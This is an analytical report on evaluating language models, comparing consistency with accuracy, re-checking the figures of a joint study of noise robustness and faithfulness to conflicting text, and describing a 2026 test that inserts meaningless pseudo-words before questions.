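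The researchers suggest that the weakest models may be too simple to react to small changes in wording, but six of the small models were most likely giving the same option number to every question. They had almost identical accuracy on every dataset: 22% on ARC-C, 25% on HellaSwag, 23% on MMLU and 27% on OpenBookQA. Unrelated models would hardly agree so closely if they were answering in different ways. Because the researchers kept the options in a fixed order, a model that always gave the same number would be perfectly consistent without reading the question. These six models may account for much of the negative correlation. A tester can catch this behaviour by shuffling the options between wordings and comparing the text of the chosen options instead of their numbers.

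Hariprasad found a less extreme case in medicine. The study put 200 questions from each of three medical datasets to five small models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, in five prompt styles. Gemma 2 had the highest consistency on all three datasets (0.845 to 0.888) and an accuracy of only 33.0 to 43.5%. This was the lowest of the four models trained to follow instructions. The fifth, Meditron, had no such training and did worse still, often failing to give a valid answer at all. On MedQA, which consists of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the four scored as follows:

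| Model | Consistency | Same answer to all five prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.698 | 19.5% | 48.0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.776 | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.800 | 41.0% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.888 | 63.5% | 40.0% |

Hariprasad concludes that consistency and accuracy are independent, but a handful of small models is limited evidence for this, and most of the accuracy differences on MedQA were too small to rule out chance. On PubMedQA, where the model answers from a supplied abstract, Gemma 2's lead in consistency could also be due to chance. The prompts mainly varied the instructions, for example by asking the model to play a physician, rather than the medical question. Still, the table shows that models of similar accuracy can differ greatly in consistency, as the two gpt-oss models did on BoolQ.

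These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues mostly compared tasks, and models are generally more consistent on tasks they do well. Hariprasad compared models of similar accuracy on the same task, so other differences between the models matter more. The negative correlation in the paraphrase study probably comes largely from models that were barely doing the task.

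Accuracy doesn't show which of two models with similar scores is more consistent. It is a more reliable guide on tasks where models make few errors, but even on IMDB, 6 to 19% of the reviews got more than one answer across the 24 configurations.

It is also uncertain whether consistency will improve by itself as models get better. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. The reliability score they used averages consistency, robustness and how well a model's confidence predicts its success. They studied agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, so the finding may not apply to answering single questions.

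### Why consistent wrong answers matter

People often check a doubtful answer by rephrasing the question. One of Hariprasad's examples asks which drug would help a woman whose chest pain wakes her at night. The right answer is isosorbide dinitrate, but Gemma 2 chose propranolol with all five prompts. A doctor who checked the answer this way would have become more confident in the wrong drug.

Gemma 2's unanimous answers on MedQA were no more accurate than its answers overall. The model gave the same answer to all five prompts on 127 questions, and 77 of these answers were wrong. That is an accuracy of 39%, compared with 40% overall. A single consistency score, here 0.888, does not show this. It is more useful to report the shares of questions that the model got consistently right (25%), got consistently wrong (38.5%) and answered differently across prompts (36.5%).

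Consistent errors are also hard to detect automatically. Many detection methods sample several answers and treat disagreement as a warning. Tan and colleagues tested detectors on self-consistent errors, meaning wrong answers for which 15 random samples all match the model's most probable answer. They measured how often a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance level. A detector based on disagreement between samples scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. A wrong answer that never changes gives such a detector almost no sign of error. Some right answers do vary and so look more suspicious, which explains how the score can fall below 0.5.

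Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes on science and trivia questions. Errors that varied became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A growing share of the remaining errors was therefore the kind that repeated questioning can't reveal. Their largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for today's frontier models. Still, it suggests that larger models might look more consistent partly because some errors stop varying, which raises agreement without making any answer right.

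Asking a different model is more promising. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a detector on a second model's internal states as it processed the first model's answer, and combined it with a similar detector for the first model. This raised the score for Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

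## A joint evaluation of 15 systems and what its figures support

Most of the studies so far measured one or two properties, each on its own models and questions, so they can't show whether a model that withstands noise also follows conflicting text or keeps its answer when the text is irrelevant. Shaier and colleagues ran all of these tests on the same models and questions and drew three conclusions about how the properties relate. The models they tested are old (GPT-4 is the newest), but the paper gives the scores for every condition, so anyone can check the conclusions by arithmetic.

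### The set-up

| Dataset | Questions in the full dataset | Answers | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | About 13,000, from science exams | Multiple choice | BERT, BigBird, Longformer, RoBERTa, ALBERT, DistilBERT |
| MedMCQA | 194,000, from medical exams | Multiple choice | The same six |
| SQuAD 1.0 | Over 100,000, on Wikipedia passages | Free | T5-small, T5-base, BART, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| AdversarialQA | 36,000, written to defeat three earlier models | Free | The same five |
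| Natural Questions | About 320,000 Google searches | Free | Three published T5 models |

The abstract refers to 15 systems, but the results cover 14, in groups of six, five and three. No system was tested on all five datasets, and the results cover 25 combinations of system and dataset. The four combinations that involve GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 have no noise scores.

The six multiple-choice systems are small models from 2018 to 2020, all descended from or closely related to BERT. Each scores every option and picks the highest. Shaier and colleagues trained them on each dataset's training questions, and did the same with the small T5 and BART models, which generate their answers. The three T5 models for Natural Questions had already been trained in earlier research on answering from memory alone.

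Each question was given to a model without text, with the original text, with a distractor from the modified ADDANY search, with up to ten conflicting texts, with a conflicting text plus a distractor, and with five irrelevant texts chosen at random from the same dataset. The input contained only the question and any text, each with a one-word label, and didn't include instructions on how to answer.

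Shaier and colleagues used SQuAD 1.0 instead of 2.0 because version 2.0 has no reference answers for questions that its passages don't answer. Without a reference answer, a tester can't check whether the model knows the answer from memory. Even in version 1.0, two annotators judged that only 69 of 100 sampled questions could be answered without the passage, so the other 31 were unsuitable for testing memory.

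The score for the irrelevant texts is no-context consistency. For the other conditions the score is accuracy, which for free answers means exact match.

### What the multiple-choice scores look like

These are the SciQ results, in per cent. Where a cell has two numbers, the left one is for known questions and the right one is for unknown questions.

| Condition | BERT | BigBird | Longformer | RoBERTa | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
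|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 52.7 | 56.4 | 55.4 | 51.9 | 45.3 | 49.6 |
| Original text | 97.4 / 95.2 | 99.1 / 96.6 | 99.5 / 98.4 | 99.5 / 96.7 | 99.2 / 97.1 | 97.4 / 94.8 |
| Original text, all questions | 96.3 | 97.9 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 96.1 |
| With distractor | 56.5 / 46.3 | 36.7 / 23.6 | 71.4 / 61.5 | 20.0 / 9.0 | 55.0 / 43.7 | 4.0 / 4.0 |
| Conflicting text | 63.1 / 69.7 | 75.2 / 78.6 | 66.3 / 71.4 | 73.4 / 77.9 | 69.4 / 74.6 | 73.0 / 76.5 |
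| Conflicting text with distractor | 29.8 / 34.9 | 11.0 / 13.1 | 31.2 / 34.2 | 17.0 / 7.3 | 20.0 / 25.9 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Same answer with irrelevant text | 82.8 / 73.8 | 78.9 / 60.4 | 81.4 / 68.4 | 76.6 / 65.1 | 80.5 / 71.4 | 67.9 / 61.7 |

And these are the MedMCQA results:

| Condition | BERT | BigBird | Longformer | RoBERTa | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 31.1 | 27.3 | 32.3 | 28.7 | 22.7 | 28.8 |
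| Original text | 84.1 / 81.6 | 83.9 / 74.5 | 84.9 / 78.4 | 88.3 / 81.2 | 76.6 / 77.9 | 84.1 / 76.6 |
| Original text, all questions | 82.9 | 79.2 | 81.7 | 84.7 | 77.3 | 80.3 |
| With distractor | 75.7 / 64.3 | 65.5 / 51.9 | 61.7 / 61.1 | 76.6 / 60.5 | 41.6 / 62.1 | 63.3 / 53.9 |
| Conflicting text | 56.5 / 61.8 | 47.9 / 55.4 | 53.2 / 55.0 | 62.1 / 60.6 | 39.8 / 42.3 | 62.5 / 60.0 |
| Conflicting text with distractor | 73.5 / 61.3 | 21.3 / 32.5 | 58.7 / 70.6 | 73.0 / 64.6 | 38.4 / 58.1 | 40.5 / 46.3 |
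| Same answer with irrelevant text | 66.7 / 61.6 | 58.8 / 53.0 | 53.5 / 50.2 | 59.4 / 51.7 | 38.8 / 34.8 | 66.9 / 62.3 |

These six models all score between 96 and 99% on SciQ with the original text, so an ordinary reading test on it would hardly distinguish them. With a distractor, their scores on known questions range from 4 to 71%. This contrast is the best argument for the evaluation, and it doesn't depend on any of the three conclusions.

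The conflicting texts lowered accuracy more on known questions than on unknown ones, for all six models and on both datasets. Shaier and colleagues plausibly attribute this difference to the conflict with memory, but that conflict seems to explain only a small part of the total loss. On SciQ, accuracy fell by 24 to 34 points on known questions and by 18 to 27 points on unknown ones. The loss was therefore roughly three quarters as large where the model had no correct memory to conflict with the text. Allowing for lucky guesses among the known questions might raise memory's share of the loss from a quarter to a third. Much of the rest may come from flaws in the edited texts.

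In the multiple-choice results, the score for all questions is the unweighted average of the known and unknown scores, although the two groups differ in size. Only 27.3% of the MedMCQA questions counted as known for BigBird, so its accuracy over all questions was about 77.1%, not 79.2%. The corresponding score for free answers is weighted by group size. The paper's text also gives RoBERTa's loss from conflicting text on known SciQ questions as 33.2 points, but the scores above put it at 26.1. The 33.2-point loss is Longformer's.

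### Long answers and exact match

The free-answer results look very different. On SQuAD, again with known questions on the left, they were:

| Condition | T5-small | T5-base | BART | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8.7 |
| Original text | 70.0 / 72.6 | 82.0 / 78.4 | 68.7 / 65.4 | 50.0 / 0.3 | 45.3 / 10.4 |
| With distractor | 60.0 / 68.9 | 76.0 / 75.4 | 60.4 / 59.9 | – | – |
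| Conflicting text | 53.1 / 63.5 | 75.6 / 64.7 | 55.0 / 50.2 | 33.3 / 0.1 | 12.1 / 6.5 |
| Same answer with irrelevant text | 45.9 / 25.8 | 65.1 / 21.3 | 48.3 / 24.0 | 2.7 / 2.6 | 32.3 / 0.6 |

On all questions with the original text, GPT-4 scored 13.4% and T5-small 72.6%. People who have used both would not consider T5-small the better reader, but it had trained on SQuAD and so had learned to answer in the few words that the reference answers use. GPT-4 received no instruction to be brief.

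GPT-4's score on known questions also points to the wording. It had produced the exact reference answer to all of these questions without any text, but when it received a passage containing that answer, it matched the reference only 45.3% of the time. It probably wrote fuller sentences when it had a passage to draw on, since a passage containing the answer is unlikely to have made it get more than half of the questions wrong.

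In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, Adlakha and colleagues (2023) measured how accurately exact match scores such answers. They gave four models (Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2) retrieved passages and had people judge 1,200 responses from cases where the search had found the right passage. The judges accepted 961 responses as correct, but exact match rejected 78% of those. It accepted only one of the 239 responses the judges considered wrong.

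To find out why, they examined 448 responses that people had accepted but that had an F1 of 0.3 or less. About 61% were more elaborate than the reference, such as a whole sentence where the reference was "yes". Another 11% answered open-ended questions in a valid way that the reference didn't cover.

The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. Adlakha and colleagues also scored answers by recall, the share of the words in the reference answer that appear in the response. On Natural Questions they compared their models with FiD, a small system trained for that dataset:

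| System | Exact match | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| FiD | 46.6% | 54.5% |
| Flan-T5 | 41.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4% | 58.0% |
| Llama 2 | 0.6% | 59.3% |

GPT-3.5 scores very poorly on exact match but beats the specialist model on recall. Recall agreed with the human judgements much better than exact match did, but it gives full marks to the wrong answer "The winner was not Annie Ernaux" because that sentence contains every word of the reference answer.

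That study used GPT-4 only as a grader, so the evidence that its answers were too long comes from the behaviour of similar models and from its odd scores for known questions. The size of the effect is also uncertain. If exact match accepted 22% of GPT-4's correct answers, the average rate for the four models, a score of 13.4% would mean that about 61% of its answers were correct. But the table suggests that this rate varies enormously between models, so the average can't be used to correct GPT-4's score.

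Long answers probably don't explain everything either. When Shaier and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-3.5's responses by hand, only 28 answered the question. They don't report which tests the responses came from, so some of the failures may be reasonable replies to an irrelevant text.

Scoring by exact wording also distorts the other GPT scores, especially consistency, because two free-form answers rarely match word for word. When given an irrelevant text, GPT-4 repeated its earlier answer on only 0.6% of the unknown SQuAD questions. Even a sensible reply, such as saying that the passage didn't mention the matter, would count as a change.

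Shaier and colleagues conclude, on thin evidence, that larger versions of a model contain more knowledge and withstand distractors better. The GPT models have no noise scores, so the claim about distractors comes from T5-small and T5-base. T5-base lost less on known SQuAD questions (6.0 points against 10.0), but fewer than 1% of the questions were known to either model. On known AdversarialQA questions, the two lost almost the same, 4.7 and 4.6 points. On known Natural Questions, one of the two large T5 models lost 17.2 points, while T5-small lost 9.9.

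The large T5 models on Natural Questions show that a model can fail both to follow a conflicting text and to disregard an irrelevant one. The better of them answered 85.9% of its known questions correctly with the original text, but followed a conflicting text only 10.5% of the time. With an irrelevant text, it kept its answer on only 44.6% of known questions. Its training on memory alone might explain why it rarely followed conflicting texts, but the result with irrelevant texts shows that it did not simply ignore what it was given.

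### Do models that withstand noise keep their answers?

The paper contradicts itself on this question. According to the abstract, systems that are less susceptible to noise are "not necessarily more consistent" when the text is irrelevant, but according to the introduction, they are. The results section agrees with the abstract, but Shaier's 2025 thesis repeats the introduction's sentence unchanged.

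The six multiple-choice models are the best material for a check, since their scores don't depend on wording and they have sizeable groups of known and unknown questions. Shaier and colleagues compare pairs of models and report no correlations, but their scores are enough to calculate them. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the models on two measures:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

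where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the known SciQ questions, ranking the smallest loss from the distractor and the highest consistency as 1, the calculation goes like this:

| Model | Loss from distractor | Rank | Consistency | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 28.1 points | 1 | 81.4% | 2 | 1 |
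| BERT | 40.9 points | 2 | 82.8% | 1 | 1 |
| ALBERT | 44.2 points | 3 | 80.5% | 3 | 0 |
| BigBird | 62.4 points | 4 | 78.9% | 4 | 0 |
| RoBERTa | 79.5 points | 5 | 76.6% | 5 | 0 |
| DistilBERT | 93.4 points | 6 | 67.9% | 6 | 0 |

The sum of d² is 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. The four groups of questions give the following correlations with consistency, first with noise robustness measured by the loss and then with accuracy under noise in its place:

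| Questions | Small loss from distractor | Accuracy with distractor |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ, known | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| SciQ, unknown | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| MedMCQA, known | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| MedMCQA, unknown | −0.75 | −0.31 |

(BERT and Longformer tie for the smaller losses on unknown MedMCQA questions, so each gets the average of the two ranks.)

Six models are very few for this purpose. They can be ranked in 720 different orders, and if the two measures were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.89 in either direction would occur in one case out of 30. The next lower possible value, 0.83, misses the usual 5% threshold. Only the 0.94 passes, while 0.66 is unremarkable. Chance alone would produce a value as extreme as 0.94 in one case out of 60, but with four correlations to choose from, the chance that at least one is that extreme could be as high as one in 15.

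The abstract is still right that a more robust model is not necessarily more consistent, since one counterexample is enough to show this. Longformer lost less than BERT on known SciQ questions but was slightly less consistent. On unknown MedMCQA questions, BigBird lost more than Longformer (22.6 points against 17.3) but was more consistent (53.0% against 50.2%).

But the figures don't show that the two properties are independent. Three of the four correlations are positive, and the introduction's version fits SciQ rather well. The case for a reversal rests on the unknown MedMCQA questions, where the models are hard to tell apart. They lose 15.8 to 22.7 points to the distractor there, compared with 36.9 to 90.8 on unknown SciQ questions. Ranking the models hides this, because a gap of 0.1 points counts the same as a gap of 30. Most of the negative correlation disappears when accuracy under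 noise is the measure.

ALBERT also strongly influences these figures. Of the six models, it lost the most on known MedMCQA questions and the least on unknown ones. Since it scored below chance without text, its split into known and unknown questions should be close to random, and its results on the two groups should be similar. They are similar with the original text (76.6% and 77.9%), but differ by 20 points with a distractor.

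One possible explanation is that the noise scores come from few questions. The ADDANY search takes a lot of computation, and Shaier and colleagues don't report how many questions they ran it on. Ten of the 24 SciQ scores that involve a distractor are whole numbers, where one would expect two or three, and samples of 100 questions would produce whole-number scores. If the samples were that small, a typical score could easily be off by five points or more, enough to change the ranking of the MedMCQA models, but the sample size is a guess based on the pattern of the digits.

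Adlakha and colleagues also had too few models when they compared metrics with human judgement. With only four, no correlation between rankings could have been significant, so they correlated the scores of the 1,200 individual responses instead. A similar analysis would suit noise and consistency much better than six averages do, because it would show whether a distractor misleads a model on the same questions where an irrelevant text changes its answer.

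### Do models that fall for noise follow conflicting text?

Shaier and colleagues conclude that most of the systems that are more susceptible to noise are also more likely to give the answer found in a conflicting text. They suggest that these systems pay more attention to everything in the text, which hurts when it contains noise but helps when it contains new information. This explanation is attractive and resembles the text-copying policy described earlier.

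Their main example is DistilBERT on SciQ, which lost the most from distractors and was nearly the best at following conflicting texts. DistilBERT is an awkward witness, since it also wrote the new answers. They name three other pairs: ALBERT and RoBERTa, Longformer and RoBERTa, and BERT and BigBird. On known SciQ questions, the more noise-prone model of each pair did follow conflicting text better. On known MedMCQA questions all three pairs go the other way:

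| Pair, with the more noise-prone model last | SciQ: following conflicting text | Pair, with the more noise-prone model last | MedMCQA: following conflicting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, RoBERTa | 69.4%, 73.4% | RoBERTa, ALBERT | 62.1%, 39.8% |
| Longformer, RoBERTa | 66.3%, 73.4% | RoBERTa, Longformer | 62.1%, 53.2% |
| BERT, BigBird | 63.1%, 75.2% | BERT, BigBird | 56.5%, 47.9% |

Six models make 15 pairs. Of these, 11 fit the claim on known SciQ questions, but only five do on known MedMCQA questions. The total is 16 out of 30, about what chance would produce.

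The rank correlations lead to the same conclusion. If noise-prone models follow conflicting text better, noise robustness and faithfulness should be negatively correlated. On known questions, the correlation is −0.71 for SciQ and 0.49 for MedMCQA. Neither is significant, and chance would produce a value at least as extreme as −0.71 about one time in seven. Without DistilBERT, the datasets differ more, with correlations of −0.80 for SciQ and 0.80 for MedMCQA, but only five models remain. On unknown questions, the correlations are −0.71 for SciQ and −0.38 for MedMCQA.

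The free-answer models don't support the claim either. On unknown SQuAD questions, which make up more than 99% of the total for T5 and BART, distractors hurt T5-base the least and BART the most. T5-base also followed conflicting text most often, and BART least often. This is the opposite of the claimed pattern, though three models are too few to prove anything.

If the proposed explanation is right, a model that attends to everything in the text should also change its answer more readily when the text is irrelevant, so faithfulness and no-context consistency should be negatively correlated. The correlation is −0.77 on known SciQ questions, as predicted, but +0.89 on known MedMCQA questions, which is just large enough to be significant.

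So the pattern appears only on SciQ, perhaps because the models really do differ there in how much they rely on the text. On MedMCQA, some models seem to be better at nearly everything. BERT does well on most of the tests and ALBERT does badly on most of them, and such differences in general skill produce positive correlations between any two properties. Without ALBERT, the correlation between noise robustness and faithfulness drops from 0.49 to 0.10. The scores don't show why the two datasets differ, and two are too few to tell which is typical.

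### Noise and conflict together

The last of the three conclusions is that conflicting knowledge and noise together can reduce performance by up to 96%. The figure comes from DistilBERT on known SciQ questions, where accuracy fell from 97.4% with the original text to 1.0% with a conflicting text and a distractor. This is a drop of 96.4 percentage points, or 99% of the original accuracy.

The distractor alone brought DistilBERT down to 4.0%, and making the text conflict as well lowered it by only three more points. The number is correct, but readers could wrongly conclude from it that the drop required both changes.

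To find out whether two changes are worse together than one would expect, a tester needs the interaction, the part of their joint effect that the separate effects don't predict. Let O be accuracy with the original text, D with a distractor, C with a conflicting text and B with both. The interaction is

I = (B − C) − (D − O).

The right bracket is the distractor's effect on the original text, and the left bracket is its effect on a conflicting text. I is zero if the distractor does equal damage in both cases, negative if noise and conflict together do more damage than the sum of their separate damages, and positive if they do less.

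For DistilBERT this gives (1.0 − 73.0) − (4.0 − 97.4) = −72.0 + 93.4 = +21.4, so the paper's most dramatic example of a combined effect has an interaction in the harmless direction. This is a floor effect rather than good news about DistilBERT. Adding up the separate losses predicts an accuracy of 73.0 − 93.4 = −20.4%, but accuracy can't fall below zero, so the interaction had to be at least +20.4 whatever the model did. That makes DistilBERT on SciQ about the worst case one could choose for studying combined damage.

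The other models' scores can fall further before reaching zero. The table below gives two predictions for known questions. The first subtracts the points lost to the distractor from C, giving C + D − O. The second assumes that the distractor removes the same share of correct answers in both cases, giving C × D/O, which can never be negative.

| Model and dataset | Predicted, same points | Predicted, same share | Actual (B) | Interaction (I) |
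|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SciQ | 22.2 | 36.6 | 29.8 | +7.6 |
| BigBird, SciQ | 12.8 | 27.8 | 11.0 | −1.8 |
| Longformer, SciQ | 38.2 | 47.6 | 31.2 | −7.0 |
| RoBERTa, SciQ | −6.1 | 14.8 | 17.0 | +23.1 |
| ALBERT, SciQ | 25.2 | 38.5 | 20.0 | −5.2 |
| DistilBERT, SciQ | −20.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | +21.4 |
| BERT, MedMCQA | 48.1 | 50.9 | 73.5 | +25.4 |
| BigBird, MedMCQA | 29.5 | 37.4 | 21.3 | −8.2 |
| Longformer, MedMCQA | 30.0 | 38.7 | 58.7 | +28.7 |
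| RoBERTa, MedMCQA | 50.4 | 53.9 | 73.0 | +22.6 |
| ALBERT, MedMCQA | 4.8 | 21.6 | 38.4 | +33.6 |
| DistilBERT, MedMCQA | 41.7 | 47.0 | 40.5 | −1.2 |

On SciQ, the result depends on whether the prediction is made in points or in shares. Three of the six models did worse than predicted in points, while all except RoBERTa did worse than predicted in shares. Neither scale is the correct one. Points are better for counting extra errors, and shares are better for measuring how much of a model's remaining ability survives. A claim about combined damage is safest when both scales agree, as they do here for BigBird, Longformer and ALBERT.

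Several of the MedMCQA results are stranger, because adding a distractor, a string of words chosen to lower accuracy, raised it. BERT answered 56.5% of the known questions correctly with a conflicting text, and 73.5% when the text also had a distractor. Accuracy also rose for Longformer and RoBERTa on both known and unknown questions, and for ALBERT on unknown ones (from 42.3% to 58.1%).

Shaier and colleagues may have tuned the distractors against the wrong answer. If they tuned them against the original answer, which is still among the options, then adding them to the conflicting texts would push the model away from that answer and towards the new one. The paper doesn't specify which answer the distractors were tuned against in this condition. If it was the new one, the gains are hard to explain. The scores may also cover different questions, in which case the interaction partly reflects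 a comparison of easy questions with hard ones.

Until that is settled, the large positive interactions on MedMCQA are not evidence that conflict protects a model from noise. Longformer's results on SciQ illustrate combined damage better than the 96% figure does. It still answered 71.4% of the known questions correctly with a distractor and 66.3% with a conflicting text, but only 31.2% with both. Its results would have looked tolerable in separate tests, and both predictions are well above 31.2%.

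## Why steady accuracy under noise does not mean steady answers

Longformer's trouble with combined noise and conflict showed up in its average accuracy, but some damage does not. If noise makes some wrong answers right and an equal number of right answers wrong, average accuracy stays the same even though the answers have changed.

### How many answers can change

Let a be a model's accuracy before a tester adds irrelevant text, b its accuracy afterwards, and x the share of questions it answers correctly both times. The model loses a − x and gains b − x, so the share of questions whose correctness changes is

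F = (a − x) + (b − x) = a + b − 2x.

The overlap x can't exceed the smaller of a and b. It also can't fall below a + b − 1 (or below zero), because the two sets of right answers have to fit into 100% of the questions. Putting these limits into the formula gives

|a − b| ≤ F ≤ min(a + b, 2 − a − b).

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 0% | 4% |
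| 90% | 91% | 1% | 19% |
| 80% | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 4% | 4% | 0% | 8% |

The second row comes from *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), which studies how predictions change when developers retrain a model. The same arithmetic applies to one model tested under two conditions. Accuracy is least informative about individual answers in the middle of its range. If a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong in both conditions, few of its answers can switch between right and wrong.

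A switch from one wrong answer to another, say from "Murakami" to "Atwood" on the 2022 prize, adds to these changes. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) gives a limit on the total. Two answers can differ only if at least one of them is wrong, so the share of changed answers is at most the sum of the two error rates, 2 − a − b. At 80% accuracy this is 40% again. At 30% it is 140%, so every answer could change.

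### Why gains and losses tend to cancel

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern when they compressed models, mostly by storing the parameters less precisely. Accuracy usually changed by no more than two points, while up to 13.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong. One would expect more answers to switch from right to wrong than the reverse, since each question has several wrong options and only one right one.

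Wrong answers may change more often because models are less sure of them. The best and second-best options are closer in probability, so a small disturbance swaps them more easily. One kind of compression changed 5.0% of Llama 2 70B's right answers on MMLU exam questions and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Suppose a model with these rates is 50% accurate and a third of its changed wrong answers become right. Its accuracy loses 2.5 percentage points and gains 2.2, a net drop of 0.3.

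At 65% accuracy, the same assumptions give a loss of about 3.3 points and a gain of 1.5, so for the two to cancel fully, the changed answers must be correct much more than a third of the time. Dutta and colleagues say that changed answers are correct more often than chance would predict, because the remaining options aren't equally likely.

Irrelevant text is a different kind of disturbance, but the reasoning should apply to anything that slightly changes a model's probabilities. It seems to apply to small edits of the question, for example. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making such edits, reports that one type of edit left accuracy almost unchanged on every model tested, although it changed around fifty of each model's answers.

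### A test with meaningless text

In July 2026, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang published a test that placed 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words, such as "cfkywa" and "pufozu", in front of questions that need no supplied text. They made the pseudo-words by combining random characters and filtering out real English words, so the text had no meaning that could mislead a model. In this report's terms, this is a test of no-context consistency with completely irrelevant text.

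The questions came from four datasets, with 500 each from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), HLE (Humanity's Last Exam, very difficult expert questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions), and 190 from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Eight models answered each question 20 times without the pseudo-words and 20 times with them. A language model judged whether the final answer was right, which avoided penalizing long answers as exact match does.

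Zhang and colleagues use three measures:

- **Per-question change (Δᵢ):** the model's accuracy on question i with the text minus its accuracy without it.
- **Instability:** the average of |Δᵢ| over all questions, so that gains and losses both count.
- **Worst-tail degradation:** the average loss among the K% of questions that lost the most. The published figures fit K = 10, which is 50 questions out of 500.

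Here is an invented example with five questions:

| Question | Right without text | Right with text | Δᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 | −40 points |
| 3 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 | +30 points |
| 4 | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 | +10 points |
| 5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 |

Accuracy is 50% in both conditions. Instability is (0 + 40 + 30 + 10 + 0)/5 = 16%. With K = 20, the tail contains only the second question, so worst-tail degradation is 40%.

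### Subtracting the noise floor

Some of that 16% would appear even if the text had no effect. If a model has a 50% chance of answering question 3 correctly, its accuracy will typically differ by about 13 percentage points between two batches of 20 attempts.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers reduces only prediction noise. On a set of 164 programming problems, averaging cut the smallest reliably detectable difference between two models answering the same questions from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

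Collecting twenty answers per condition reduces prediction noise but doesn't remove it, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the remaining noise with a bootstrap, which simulates new experiments from the recorded data. They simulate 1,000 experiments in which the text has no effect, calculate instability and worst-tail degradation in each, and subtract the resulting noise floor from the observed values. For gpt-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, observed instability was 6.5% and the noise floor was 2.2%, which leaves 4.3%.

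The correction matters even more for the tail, because picking the questions with the largest measured losses also picks those whose losses chance inflated most. The observed figure is therefore too high. For gpt-4.1 it was 30.7%, and the floor accounts for 11.0 points of that.

As a check, Zhang and colleagues split the answers into halves, used one half to pick the worst questions and measured the loss on the other. The loss was 23.5% for gpt-4.1, compared with 19.7% after subtraction, 12.0% compared with 10.0% for gpt-5.5, and 51.8% compared with 47.3% for Mistral Large 3. Subtraction seems, if anything, to overcorrect, which makes sense because chance partly cancels real changes as well as adding to them.

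### What the pseudo-words did

These are the results on two of the datasets after subtraction of the noise floor:

| Model | MMLU-Pro: instability | MMLU-Pro: worst tail | GPQA: instability | GPQA: worst tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 2.4% | 10.0% | 4.9% | 12.1% |
| gpt-5.4 | 4.6% | 26.2% | 6.2% | 21.7% |
| gpt-4.1 | 4.3% | 19.7% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.8% | 15.9% | 3.0% | 7.7% |
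| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 5.4% | 21.4% | 6.6% | 22.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8.4% | 47.3% | 11.3% | 53.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.7% | 15.3% | 1.3% | 8.5% |
| gemini-3.1-fl | 5.9% | 17.6% | 13.6% | 21.6% |

The clearest case is gpt-4.1 on MMLU-Pro. Its accuracy was 78.0%, and the pseudo-words changed it by 0.0 points, so an ordinary noise test would have given it a perfect score for robustness. Yet on the worst-hit questions, its chance of answering correctly fell by about 20 points on average.

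gpt-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four datasets, and on MMLU-Pro it had the lowest instability and the mildest tail of the eight models. High accuracy and low instability can go together, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would expect. But gpt-5.4 was about as accurate with reasoning switched off (81.2%, against 80.2% for gpt-5.5), and its instability on MMLU-Pro was nearly twice as high.

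The smaller differences in the table are less reliable, especially on GPQA, which has 190 questions. The 95% interval for gpt-oss-120b's observed instability there runs from 5.2% to 8.2%, and its noise floor is 5.3%, so its true instability could be close to zero.

### Which questions change

Individual answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Asked who came second in Group C of the 2018–19 Champions League, gpt-5.4 correctly named Liverpool when given no added text, but named Napoli in a response with the pseudo-words. Asked for the lowest price at which a manufacturer avoids a short-term loss, it wrongly included overheads when given no added text, but correctly left them out when given the pseudo-words.

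On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' per-question changes was 0.00. If some questions were simply fragile, it should have been positive, because the same questions would affect several models. Measurement noise can't explain the lack of correlation, because the changes were fairly repeatable within each model. Changes computed from two random halves of a model's answers correlated at 0.60 to 0.87. With measurements that reliable, a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as at least 0.22.

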